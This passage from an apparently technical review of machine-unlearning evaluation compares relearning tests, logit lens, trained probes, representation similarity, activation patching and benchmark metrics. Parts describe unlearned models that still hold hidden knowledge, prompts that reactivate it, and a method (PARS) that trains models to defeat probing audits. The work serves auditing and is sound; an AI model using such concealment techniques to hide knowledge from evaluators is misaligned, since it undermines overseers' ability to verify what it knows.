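A longer delay is meant to show that less of the data's influence remains. In image classification, the ranking of unlearning methods stayed largely the same when the training step size varied by a factor of 100.

However, the score depends on both the initial gap and the rate of relearning. If the gap shrinks by 10% at every step, the delay over a long run is ten times the initial gap. Another method that makes the initial gap five times larger gets five times the score, even though its model relearns at the same rate. Tran and Woo derive an upper bound with the same structure, the initial gap multiplied by a measure of how difficult the optimisation is. Methods can increase either factor without removing information, for example by making the model very wrong about the forget set or by adding noise that slows training.

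Tran and Woo's results for image generators show another problem. They had Stable Diffusion unlearn how to produce nude images, and measured the delay with a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Adding both components of their method to an existing one called SalUn lowered the nudity score from 0.500 to 0.250. But the delay also fell, from 530 to 507, so the model that seemed safer relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo attribute this to the optimiser. If that is right, the delay depends on the relearning procedure as well as on what remains in the model.

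Relearning speed is more informative when compared with a reference model's speed, as in the experiment with Korean. A reference model also relearns eventually, so an unlearned model should match its pace rather than relearn as slowly as possible. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a reference model's entire relearning curve as its target. Without such a curve, even very fast relearning is hard to interpret. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a planted secret came back after one to three training steps, whichever part of the model the researchers had edited. The unedited model needed two. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed, and it has other evidence from inside the model. Drawing that conclusion from speed alone would require knowing how many steps a model needs to learn the secret for the first time.

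Whether an unlearned model relearns deleted content faster or slower than a retrained model can depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after the same brief relearning. Every unlearned model learned less of the deleted content than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Although each result comes from a single run, the difference is a reason not to assume that a finding on one dataset holds for another. Slower relearning also does not prove that the removal was especially thorough. The retrained model had never seen the deleted digits, so if an unlearned model learns them more slowly, unlearning must have left something that impedes learning.

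### When the knowledge does not come back

A single test can provide strong evidence that some of the deleted knowledge survived unlearning, if the unlearned model recovers more of it than a model that was never trained on it. The test doesn't show which training document the knowledge came from, or whether ordinary users would ever see it if a company kept the weights private.

Failure to recover anything is weaker evidence, because it has many possible causes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of four language models and grouped the results by how unlearning had affected each version. Models that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had severely damaged regained at most 1.2 percentage points and remained severely damaged. Neither group had shown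 any sign of clean removal. Another severely damaged model improved because retraining had restored some of its general ability, not because the deleted knowledge had returned. Scores on unrelated questions before and after retraining help to identify all of these cases.

An attempt to recover deleted knowledge may also fail because it uses the wrong method, even though the knowledge is still there. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that retraining methods from work on language models did poorly at restoring forgotten categories in image classifiers, but a technique designed around the way those classifiers group similar pictures restored them.

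The results on birthdays are among the better evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining on other birthdays left the model about as ignorant of the test birthdays as a model that had never seen them. The birthdays were independent of one another, and the same kind of test had worked on a model in which Deeb and Roger had deliberately hidden birthdays. The methods may still have hidden each birthday separately, in a way that training on others can't undo. The result also covers only random facts that a model had just learned by fine-tuning, and the same two methods failed on everything the model had learned in pretraining.

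## Measurements inside the model

Recovery tests look for deleted knowledge by changing the model or the prompt. Anyone who has the weights can also examine the unlearned model without changing it.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, and passes it through a series of layers that each add something to it. After the last layer, the *unembedding matrix* turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text, but the weights are the same for every text.

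A measurement inside the model can show that information is present, that the model can use it, or only that unlearning has changed something. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe years of work cataloguing the information in hidden states, and caution that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

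### The logit lens

The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. It shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. If the lens ranks "Stephen" first at layer 20 of 32 for the prompt "*The Shining* was written by", information about the author is present at that layer, even if the model's final output is another name.

The lens doesn't show whether the model uses that information. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

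Failing to find the answer is weaker evidence than finding it, because the unembedding matrix fits the last layer's format and earlier layers may hold the same fact in another format. The *tuned lens* learns a translation for each layer, which gives better-calibrated predictions according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). But unlearning can change the format, and a translation learned on the original model may then fail too.

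*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the logit lens to check whether knowledge has been removed. When the researchers edited layer 30, the lens could still read the forget set about as well as before. When they edited layers 9 and 16, recall dropped to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi, and the paper concludes that the knowledge is gone from the model's internal representations. The layer 30 result is good evidence that the knowledge survived. The near-zero results could mean that the edits removed the facts or that they moved them into a format the lens can't read.

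### Trained probes

A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict something from hidden states. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of their numbers. After applying RMU, the WMDP paper trained linear probes to answer its multiple-choice questions, and the probes did poorly at every layer.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each layer to generate the deleted answers from that layer's hidden states. Each probe started as a copy of the unlearned model's unembedding matrix. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, most unlearned models leaked more through their hidden states than through their outputs. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with NPO answered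 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

RMU did worse on this test than its earlier results suggested it would. It had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP biology, 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO, yet the writing probe recovered more from it. The linear probes' failure to find the knowledge therefore didn't show that it was gone.

When a probe succeeds, it may have learned the answers, or how to guess them, during its own training. Testing on held-out questions doesn't rule this out on TOFU, because Feng and colleagues found that training on questions about some authors helps with questions about others. The experiment also needs a probe trained on a reference model. The same control is needed for the news articles, where the unlearned models' own continuations scored close to zero. Any fluent continuation shares some common words with the real article, so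 a probe could raise the score just by restoring fluent text.

Even a well-controlled probe can miss a fact that the weights still hold, because hidden states contain only what the model has retrieved for the current text. For example, if unlearning scrambles an author's name in an early layer, the model may never retrieve the author's birthplace. No probe on the later layers would then find the birthplace, although the weights that store it haven't changed.

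Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain how a fact can be in the last hidden state without affecting the output. The model computes its scores as $WR + b$, where $R$ is the hidden state, $W$ the unembedding matrix and $b$ a constant. If $Wv$ has the same value for every token, moving $R$ in the direction $v$ raises all the scores equally, for example from (2, 1, 0) to (7, 6, 5). The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores, so information stored along $v$ does not affect the output.

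This shows that a model could hide information in this way, not that unlearning methods make it do so. Their theorem also measures the information in the hidden states without holding the question fixed. A model that was never trained on the facts still has different hidden states for different questions, and anyone with the answer key could match each state to its answer. A positive value on this measure therefore doesn't show that the model has stored any of the facts.

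Their own method, PARS, trains a model to make writing probes fail. After PARS, the probe at layer 28 answered the question about the stag party with "2 Silicon Valley techies". The answer reveals nothing, but a model that had never read the article would probably have guessed a year. Once a method has trained a model against one kind of probe, testers need a different kind to check it.

### An audit in bits

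Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use probes to estimate how much information has gone and how much is left. Their target is membership in the forget set, not the facts in it. Let $Y$ be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and let $B$ and $U$ be the text's hidden states in the original and the unlearned model. They split the information about $Y$ as follows:

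$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only }B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{only }U} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

They call $I_{\text{only }B}$ *unlearned knowledge*, because only the original model has it, and $I_{\text{shared}}$ *residual knowledge*, because it is available from either model.

The residual is estimated by training one linear probe on each model's last layer and penalising the two for disagreeing. The estimate is the initial uncertainty about $Y$ minus the probes' average remaining uncertainty. If half of the texts are in the forget set, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Two probes that always gave the correct label a probability of 90% would leave 0.15 bits, so the estimate would be 0.85 bits.

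The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model during unlearning.

| Model | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
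| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Reference model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

All five methods easily pass the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05, but all leave more residual knowledge than the reference model has. The reference model serves as a control, because the probes would have succeeded on it too if they had only recognised the forget set's subject matter. The methods ranked in the same order on Gemma 9B, Qwen 7B and two smaller models. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference attack.

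The individual numbers are less reliable than this consistency suggests. By the first equation, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the information in the original model, which doesn't depend on the unlearning method. In the table, however, the sum rises from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. At least one of these four estimates must be off by about 0.06 bits or more, which is as large as the difference in residual knowledge between SimNPO and RMU. The difference in residual knowledge between gradient ascent and RMU is much larger and probably real.

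Goel, Ritter and Gurevych call their estimate of the residual a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that information remains, but the estimate can't establish that it has gone. RMU's good result here doesn't contradict its poor result with writing probes, because a model that no longer reveals which texts it trained on may still hold the answers to questions about them.

### Similarity of representations

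Researchers can also compare the hidden states of two models without looking for any particular fact. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) does this for a whole set of texts. Run both models on the same texts, put one layer's hidden states into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per text, and subtract each column's average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

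where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of states differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied CKA and related measures to Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On Yi-6B, one round of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. The researchers report that the representations still stayed largely intact after a single round, and that small changes near the output can greatly lower scores without disturbing the underlying features.

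CKA measures only how much has changed. High similarity to the original model is consistent with suppression, but a reference model trained without just a few documents would probably also be very similar to the original, because a single fact hardly affects an average over many texts. Greater similarity between the unlearned model and the reference model is also weak evidence that knowledge was removed. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, point out that unlearning can alter the geometry of the hidden states without removing knowledge. They raise a similar objection to *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each weight. They argue that it reflects the course of training more than what the model knows.

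### Traces of a concept in the weights

The methods so far depend on the texts that the tester feeds to the model. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for knowledge in the weights directly. Part of each layer adds up thousands of fixed vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by a coefficient $m_j$ that depends on the text:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j m_j v_j.$$

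Multiplying a vector $v_j$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. One vector in layer 20 of Llama 2 promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row", "Herm" and "wand".

Llama 2 7B has 352,256 such vectors. The researchers discarded 30% with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the rest expressed a single concept, and then reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that vector's concept changed substantially while its answers about five other concepts stayed similar. This left 105 vectors in Llama 2 and 180 in another model, OLMo 7B.

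They then unlearned each concept with several methods. The table shows four results for Llama 2. The middle column gives the overlap between the 200 tokens that the concept's vector promoted most before unlearning and the 200 it promoted most afterwards, where 1 means the lists are identical. The other scores use ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers with those it gave before unlearning, so a low score means the answers changed. MEMIT edits selected layers, and Needle damages only the concept's vector.

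| Method | Answers about the concept | Overlap of promoted tokens | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.347 | 0.988 | 0.377 |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting | 0.400 | 0.980 | 0.496 |
| MEMIT | 0.159 | 0.813 | 0.539 |
| Needle | 0.588 | 0.022 | 0.678 |

Gradient ascent changed the answers greatly but left the vector almost untouched. It also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so a large part of its effect was general damage. Needle destroyed the vector, yet the answers about the concept changed less than under any other method in the table. The vector clearly matters, since damaging a random concept vector left the answers almost the same. But much of the knowledge must be stored elsewhere, as Hong, Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

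An intact vector is therefore good evidence that the weights still contain part of the knowledge, but destroying the vector does little to show that the rest is gone. The researchers also chose concepts that each had a clear vector, and many concepts may not have one.

Whether the model can still use the vector depends on the vector's coefficient. For ten concepts, the average coefficient was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO. A prompt designed to get around the unlearning raised the unlearned model's average to 2.03. Hong, Yu and colleagues take such increases as a sign that these prompts reactivate suppressed knowledge. But the same prompt also raised the original model's average, from 2.50 to 3.34, so the effect isn't specific to unlearned models.

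### The Unlearning Depth Score

A more direct test of whether information is usable is to give it to a model that can use it. Lee, Kim and Jo do this with *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state in one model with the corresponding state from another and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Their *Unlearning Depth Score* (UDS), from May 2026, needs the original model, the reference model and the unlearned model. The procedure for each question in the forget set is as follows.

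1. Run the original model on the question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability of each token in the part of the answer that states the fact, such as "historical fiction".
2. Run the reference model on the same text. Copy its hidden states at one layer, at the positions that predict those tokens, into the original model. Record how far the average log-probability falls, and repeat this for every layer. Call the fall at layer $l$ $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$.
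3. Keep only the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ is above 0.05. At these layers, the original model has something that the reference model lacks.
4. Repeat the patching with the unlearned model's hidden states to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$.
5. Divide the second fall by the first at each layer, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and take a weighted average:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l,\ 0,\ 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}.$$

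The weights give more influence to layers where the original and reference models differ most. The unlearned model's score is the average over all questions. The score is 1 if the unlearned model's states are as unhelpful as those of a model that never saw the fact, and 0 if they work as well as the original model's own states.

Here is an invented example with two layers.

| Layer | Fall with the reference model's states | Fall with the unlearned model's states | Ratio |
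|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

A fall of 1.6 means that each answer token becomes about five times less likely on average. The score is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.25 + 1.6 \times 0.75}{0.4 + 1.6} = \frac{1.3}{2.0} = 0.65.$$

An unweighted average would be 0.50. Layer 14 has four times the weight of layer 10 because replacing its states with the reference model's reduces the original model's performance four times as much.

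### Checks with partly trained models

Lee, Kim and Jo tested the scale by applying the score to models trained without some of TOFU's 20 forget-set authors. These models hadn't undergone unlearning, so the right score was roughly the share of the forget set missing from their training data.

| Share of the forget set never seen | 1B parameters | 3B parameters | 8B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the original model) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
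| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% (the reference model) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top and bottom rows follow almost automatically from the definition, because they compare the original or the reference model with itself. The middle rows are the real test, and they come close to the right values at all three model sizes. The researchers suggest that the slight decline may arise because leaving out a little data changes a larger model's hidden states less. The check supports the scale for knowledge the model never learned, but it doesn't test whether the score can detect knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden.

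One of their case studies does bear on hidden knowledge. A model had been trained to unlearn the answer "historical fiction" by preferring refusals. The logit lens, converted to the same scale as UDS, gave 0.801, which suggests that most of the knowledge had gone. UDS gave 0.209, which suggests that most of it remained. At layer 13, the lens gave the answer an even lower probability than it did for the reference model. But when the researchers patched that layer's states into the original model, the answer's log-probability fell by only 0.299, compared with 1.299 for the reference model's states. The states had changed enough to make the lens reading misleading, but the original model could still use them to predict the answer.

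Scores also varied by question type. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" scored 0.624 on 21 yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on every other type, including names, book titles and biographical details. Its hidden states on those questions still worked almost as well as the original model's.

### What the score can miss

The patched model still contains the deleted fact in its later layers. If the unlearned model's hidden state identifies the right author but no longer contains the genre, those layers may supply the genre themselves. The baseline doesn't fully correct for this, because the reference model was not trained on the author and its states give the later layers less information. A low score is therefore strong evidence that something specific to the fact survives, though not necessarily the answer itself. The score also reflects what the original model can use,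 which may be more than the unlearned model can use on its own.

A high score can also be misleading. If unlearning filled the hidden states with noise, patching would ruin the original model's answer and the score would be 1, even if the weights still stored the fact. Lee, Kim and Jo acknowledge that capping the score at 1 makes excessive unlearning look like perfect unlearning, and they recommend also checking the model's general abilities. But, as with forget quality, that check would miss damage confined to the forgotten subject.

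The method also requires the exact location of the answer in the text. For TOFU, the researchers had GPT-5.2 mark the boundary between the introductory words and the fact. This works for a name or a genre, but it's less clear how to apply it to a long explanation or a laboratory procedure, where the dangerous knowledge has no single location. The researchers tested the score only on TOFU.

The need for a reference model is a bigger obstacle for knowledge from pretraining. Lee, Kim and Jo left out the reference model and averaged $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$ over all layers and questions. The ranking of 150 unlearned models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the average has no fixed scale, because without a reference model it is unknown how large the fall would be for a model that had never learned the material. An engineer who removed hazardous biology from Llama 3 could use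 the average to compare two attempts, but not to tell whether either had removed enough.

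## Tests of the metrics on models with known training data

A metric can provide evidence of removal only if it scores models that have the target knowledge differently from models that don't. Researchers can check this by training both kinds of model, so they know in advance which ones have the knowledge. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics this way in *OpenUnlearning*. Two later studies repeated the check with other formulas and models, and their rankings differ considerably from the original.

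### Sixty models, half of them trained on the facts

Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned 60 Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters on TOFU. Thirty learned the facts about 20 of TOFU's fictional authors, and thirty were not trained on those facts. The researchers varied the style of the training data because a metric might otherwise separate the two groups by style. The models with the facts learned them from the original answers, reworded answers or encyclopedia-style biographies. The models without the facts trained on the other authors alone, or on the other authors plus either false answers to the questions about those 20 or biographies of real celebrities. The researchers used five learning rates and two stopping points for each of the six datasets.

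The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more knowledge. For the truth ratio, they divided the probability of the reworded correct answer by the sum of that probability and the probability of a false answer. A metric's *faithfulness* is its AUC for separating the two groups, or the chance that a random model with the facts scores higher than a random model without them. ROUGE had a faithfulness of 0.79, so it ranked about a fifth of the 900 possible pairs in the wrong order. The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness, 0.95. By a standard approximation, a faithfulness near 0.9 from two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a difference of 0.02 between two metrics could easily be due to chance.

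Faithfulness also doesn't cover the hardest case, a model trained to hide facts it knows. All 30 models with the facts had learned them in the ordinary way. A metric could separate the groups perfectly and still miss a fact in a model that has learned to refuse. The model in which Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays would be a harder test.

### Stability after unlearning

Dorna and colleagues addressed hidden knowledge with a second test, on roughly 400 models that had each been through one of eight unlearning methods. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. For each metric, they also excluded models that the metric didn't classify as unlearned, using the cut-off that best separated the original 60 models. They then made two changes to the remaining models and scored them again.

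The first change stored the weights at 4-bit precision, which adds no information about the authors, so the knowledge score shouldn't rise. The other was one pass of training on the forget set. This does teach the facts, so the researchers gave a reference model the same training and compared the gains. If $m$ is the knowledge score before a change, $m'$ the score afterwards and $\Delta = m' - m$, the two stability scores are

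$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\ 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\ 1\right).$$

*OpenUnlearning* prints the first ratio inverted, but its description of the test fits only the version given here, and Lee, Kim and Jo restate it the same way. If relearning raises the unlearned model's score by 0.4 and the reference model's by 0.2, then $R = 0.5$. A low value suggests that the metric had missed knowledge still in the model.

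The *robustness* of a metric is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and its overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. The harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$, which stays close to the smaller number. A metric that gives every model the same score is perfectly stable, but the harmonic mean keeps it from ranking well. The table shows six of the 12 metrics.

| Metric | Faithfulness | 4-bit precision | Relearning | Overall |
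|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct tokens before each one. Paraphrased ROUGE compares the model's answer with a reworded version of the correct one.

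Three of the four membership inference attacks scored 0.92 or 0.93 for faithfulness, but none scored above 0.61 for stability at 4-bit precision. The researchers ran the stability test only on models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, where lower precision restores the most knowledge, so the low scores come from an unfavourable case.

### Extraction strength

*Extraction strength* measures how much of the correct answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the answer has $|y|$ tokens and $k$ is the smallest number that the tester must supply, then

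$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}.$$

A model that writes the whole answer from the question alone scores 1. The sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience" has 14 tokens if each word counts as one and "Yun-Hwa" counts as two. A model that must be given the first eight tokens, up to "in", before it can finish the sentence scores $1 - 8/14 = 0.43$.

Extraction strength may do well because the tester supplies the start of the answer. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning on TOFU often suppresses the stock phrase that leads up to a fact more than the fact itself. A tester who supplies the phrase gets past that suppression. An earlier comparison of four metrics, by Wang and colleagues in 2025, also ranked extraction strength first.

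Because extraction strength requires an exact match, a low score doesn't rule out a leak. If the model continues from "in" with "English to reach a wide audience", it reveals the language but misses the word "global", so the tester has to supply 13 words and the score drops to 0.07. Scores under this name also aren't always comparable, because *EvoMU* uses it for the average probability of the correct answer under a set of prompts designed to extract that answer.

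### Ranking the unlearning methods

Dorna and colleagues then ranked the eight unlearning methods. Their forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorisation, the truth ratio and the probability of a reworded answer, reversed so that a higher score means less knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those for a reference model. The utility score covers general ability and fluent writing. AltPO, one of the methods in the table, trains the model to prefer plausible invented answers.

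| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

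SimNPO ranks first when all three scores count, but without the privacy score, gradient difference moves from last to first. The reference model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, so a method that scores 0.97 has gone far past the target. The reference model's value of 0.47 in the last column is calculated from its forgetting and utility scores (the published table repeats 0.58 there). With that value, six of the eight methods would outrank the reference model they are supposed to match. Including privacy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the forgetting score still rises as a method moves past 0.31. Scoring forgetting by its distance from 0.31 would make more sense.

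The choice of settings for each method matters about as much as the formula. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings per method and kept the one with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of this step because measuring it requires a reference model. Lee, Kim and Jo chose settings by all three scores, and AltPO rose from a tie for fourth place to first, with an overall score of 0.78 and a privacy score of 0.95. The two groups also searched different ranges of settings, so the criterion may not explain the whole change. When Lee, Kim and Jo added their Unlearning Depth Score to the privacy score, SimNPO overtook NPO for second place.

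### Counting changes in both directions

The original stability formulas lower a metric's score only when the unlearned model appears to recover too much. Lee, Kim and Jo object that this overlooks errors in the other direction. A model may write worse at 4-bit precision, for example, and its ROUGE score may drop although it knows as much as before. Under the original formula, ROUGE would still count as perfectly stable. They propose

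$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ref}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

Here is how the two versions score some invented results.

| Result | Original formula | Symmetric formula |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 at 4-bit precision | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Score falls from 0.4 to 0.2 at 4-bit precision | 1 | 0.67 |
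| Relearning adds 0.4 to the unlearned model and 0.2 to the reference | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Relearning adds 0.1 to the unlearned model and 0.2 to the reference | 1 | 0.67 |

If relearning moves the two models' scores in opposite directions, the symmetric $R$ is 0.

Lee, Kim and Jo applied these formulas to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, again using TOFU and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The overall scores changed as follows.

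| Metric | Original formula, 2025 | Symmetric formula, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | – | 0.95 |
| Logit lens | – | 0.90 |
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | – | 0.05 |

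Extraction strength still ranks first among the original 12 metrics, but the truth ratio drops from joint third to ninth, below all four membership inference attacks.

The new formula can't explain all of these changes. If a model recovers too much and has an original score of $x$, its symmetric score is $2x/(1+x)$, which is never lower than $x$. Yet the relearning score fell from 0.43 to 0.23 for the truth ratio and from 0.45 to 0.06 for paraphrased ROUGE. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute the low ROUGE scores to unlearned models that recover much faster than the reference model. For a symmetric score of 0.06, a typical unlearned model would have to gain about 30 times as much as the reference model, and the original formula would score it even lower, at about 0.03. If their explanation is right, the scores fell because the set of models was different. Otherwise, some models must have gained less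 than the reference model or moved the opposite way, which the original formula was not designed to catch.

The choice of models also seems to have affected the membership inference results. The stability of Min-K% at 4-bit precision rose from 0.48 in the original study to 0.92 in the later one. If both studies averaged over models, the original models could have scored at most 0.65 under the symmetric formula. The rest of the increase probably came from the range of learning rates, since Dorna and colleagues used only models unlearned at the lowest rate for this test, while the later set covered several. Their warning that these attacks are unstable may therefore apply mainly to models that unlearning has changed only slightly.

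The studies also differ in other uncontrolled ways. Each metric is tested on its own subset of models, because a model counts only if that metric classifies it as unlearned. Both studies define faithfulness the same way, yet the faithfulness score fell from 0.90 to 0.82 for exact memorisation and from 0.79 to 0.72 for ROUGE. Rerunning both formulas on one set of models would show how much each difference contributes.

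The harmonic mean makes the changes look larger. With it, the truth ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.54 and paraphrased ROUGE from 0.72 to 0.21. With ordinary averages at both steps, the truth ratio would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.78 and paraphrased ROUGE from 0.79 to 0.67. A low overall score may be reasonable for a metric with one very poor result, but the separate columns are more informative.

It is also debatable whether slow recovery should count against a metric. Unlearning can leave a model slower than a reference model to learn the deleted material, as *UNO* reported for handwritten digits. When a metric correctly shows slow recovery in such a model, the symmetric formula still lowers the metric's score.

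The team that designed the Unlearning Depth Score also designed the new formula that gives it the top score. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the metric's faithfulness of 0.97 doesn't depend on the formula. But the metric uses a reference model and the hidden states, which most of its competitors don't. The logit lens also used both in this test, so it is the fairer comparison. Extraction strength came close to both metrics without using a reference model or hidden states, so it looks like the best choice for a tester who has no reference model and knows the exact wording of the answers.

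### Models that also see images

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) ranked the metrics in yet another order. The study tested 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, using MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people. BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with the correct one, came first at 0.95, followed by ROUGE-L at 0.92 and the truth ratio at 0.90. The study didn't include extraction strength.

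A later study followed *OpenUnlearning* but applied the 4-bit formula to a forgetting score, in effect $1 - m$, instead of the knowledge score $m$. This makes a large difference when $m$ is small. For example, if lower precision doubles a model's knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.10, the forgetting score falls only from 0.95 to 0.90.

| Protocol | Calculation | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.50 |
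| Lee, Kim and Jo | 1 − 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.95 |

Knowledge scores in this experiment were low even before unlearning. The model correctly filled in only 13.5% of the blanks in sentences about the people to be forgotten, and its ROUGE-L score was 0.24. A model that went from no correct blanks back to 13.5% would still have a stability of 0.86, so the 0.995 that Chen and colleagues report for the fill-in-the-blank test is not impressive.

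The relearning formula only compares changes, so switching from knowledge to forgetting doesn't affect it. The relearning scores were still high, at 0.96 for ROUGE-L and 0.99 for BLEU. A plausible reason is that there was little to regain, since the reference model filled in 12.5% of the blanks, only one percentage point fewer than the original model.

The study's comparison of unlearning methods has the same problem. The original model, with no unlearning, scored 0.622 overall, higher than three of the ten methods and close to the two winners, which tied at 0.647. Gradient ascent had the best robustness score, 0.88, but a utility of 0.07. Chen and colleagues recognise that the resulting model may resist attacks partly because it can barely answer anything.

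### Checking the experiment before using the metric

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) proposes interpreting unlearning scores only from experiments that pass three checks. The checks apply to the whole experiment (the model, the data, the scoring and the training code), so the same metric can be usable in one experiment but not in another.

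The first check is whether there was anything to forget. Let $A_f$ be accuracy on the forget set and $A_r$ accuracy on the retain set. The original model must have learned the forget set noticeably better than the reference model without differing much elsewhere:

$$A_f^{\text{original}} - A_f^{\text{reference}} \ge 0.15, \qquad |A_r^{\text{original}} - A_r^{\text{reference}}| \le 0.03.$$

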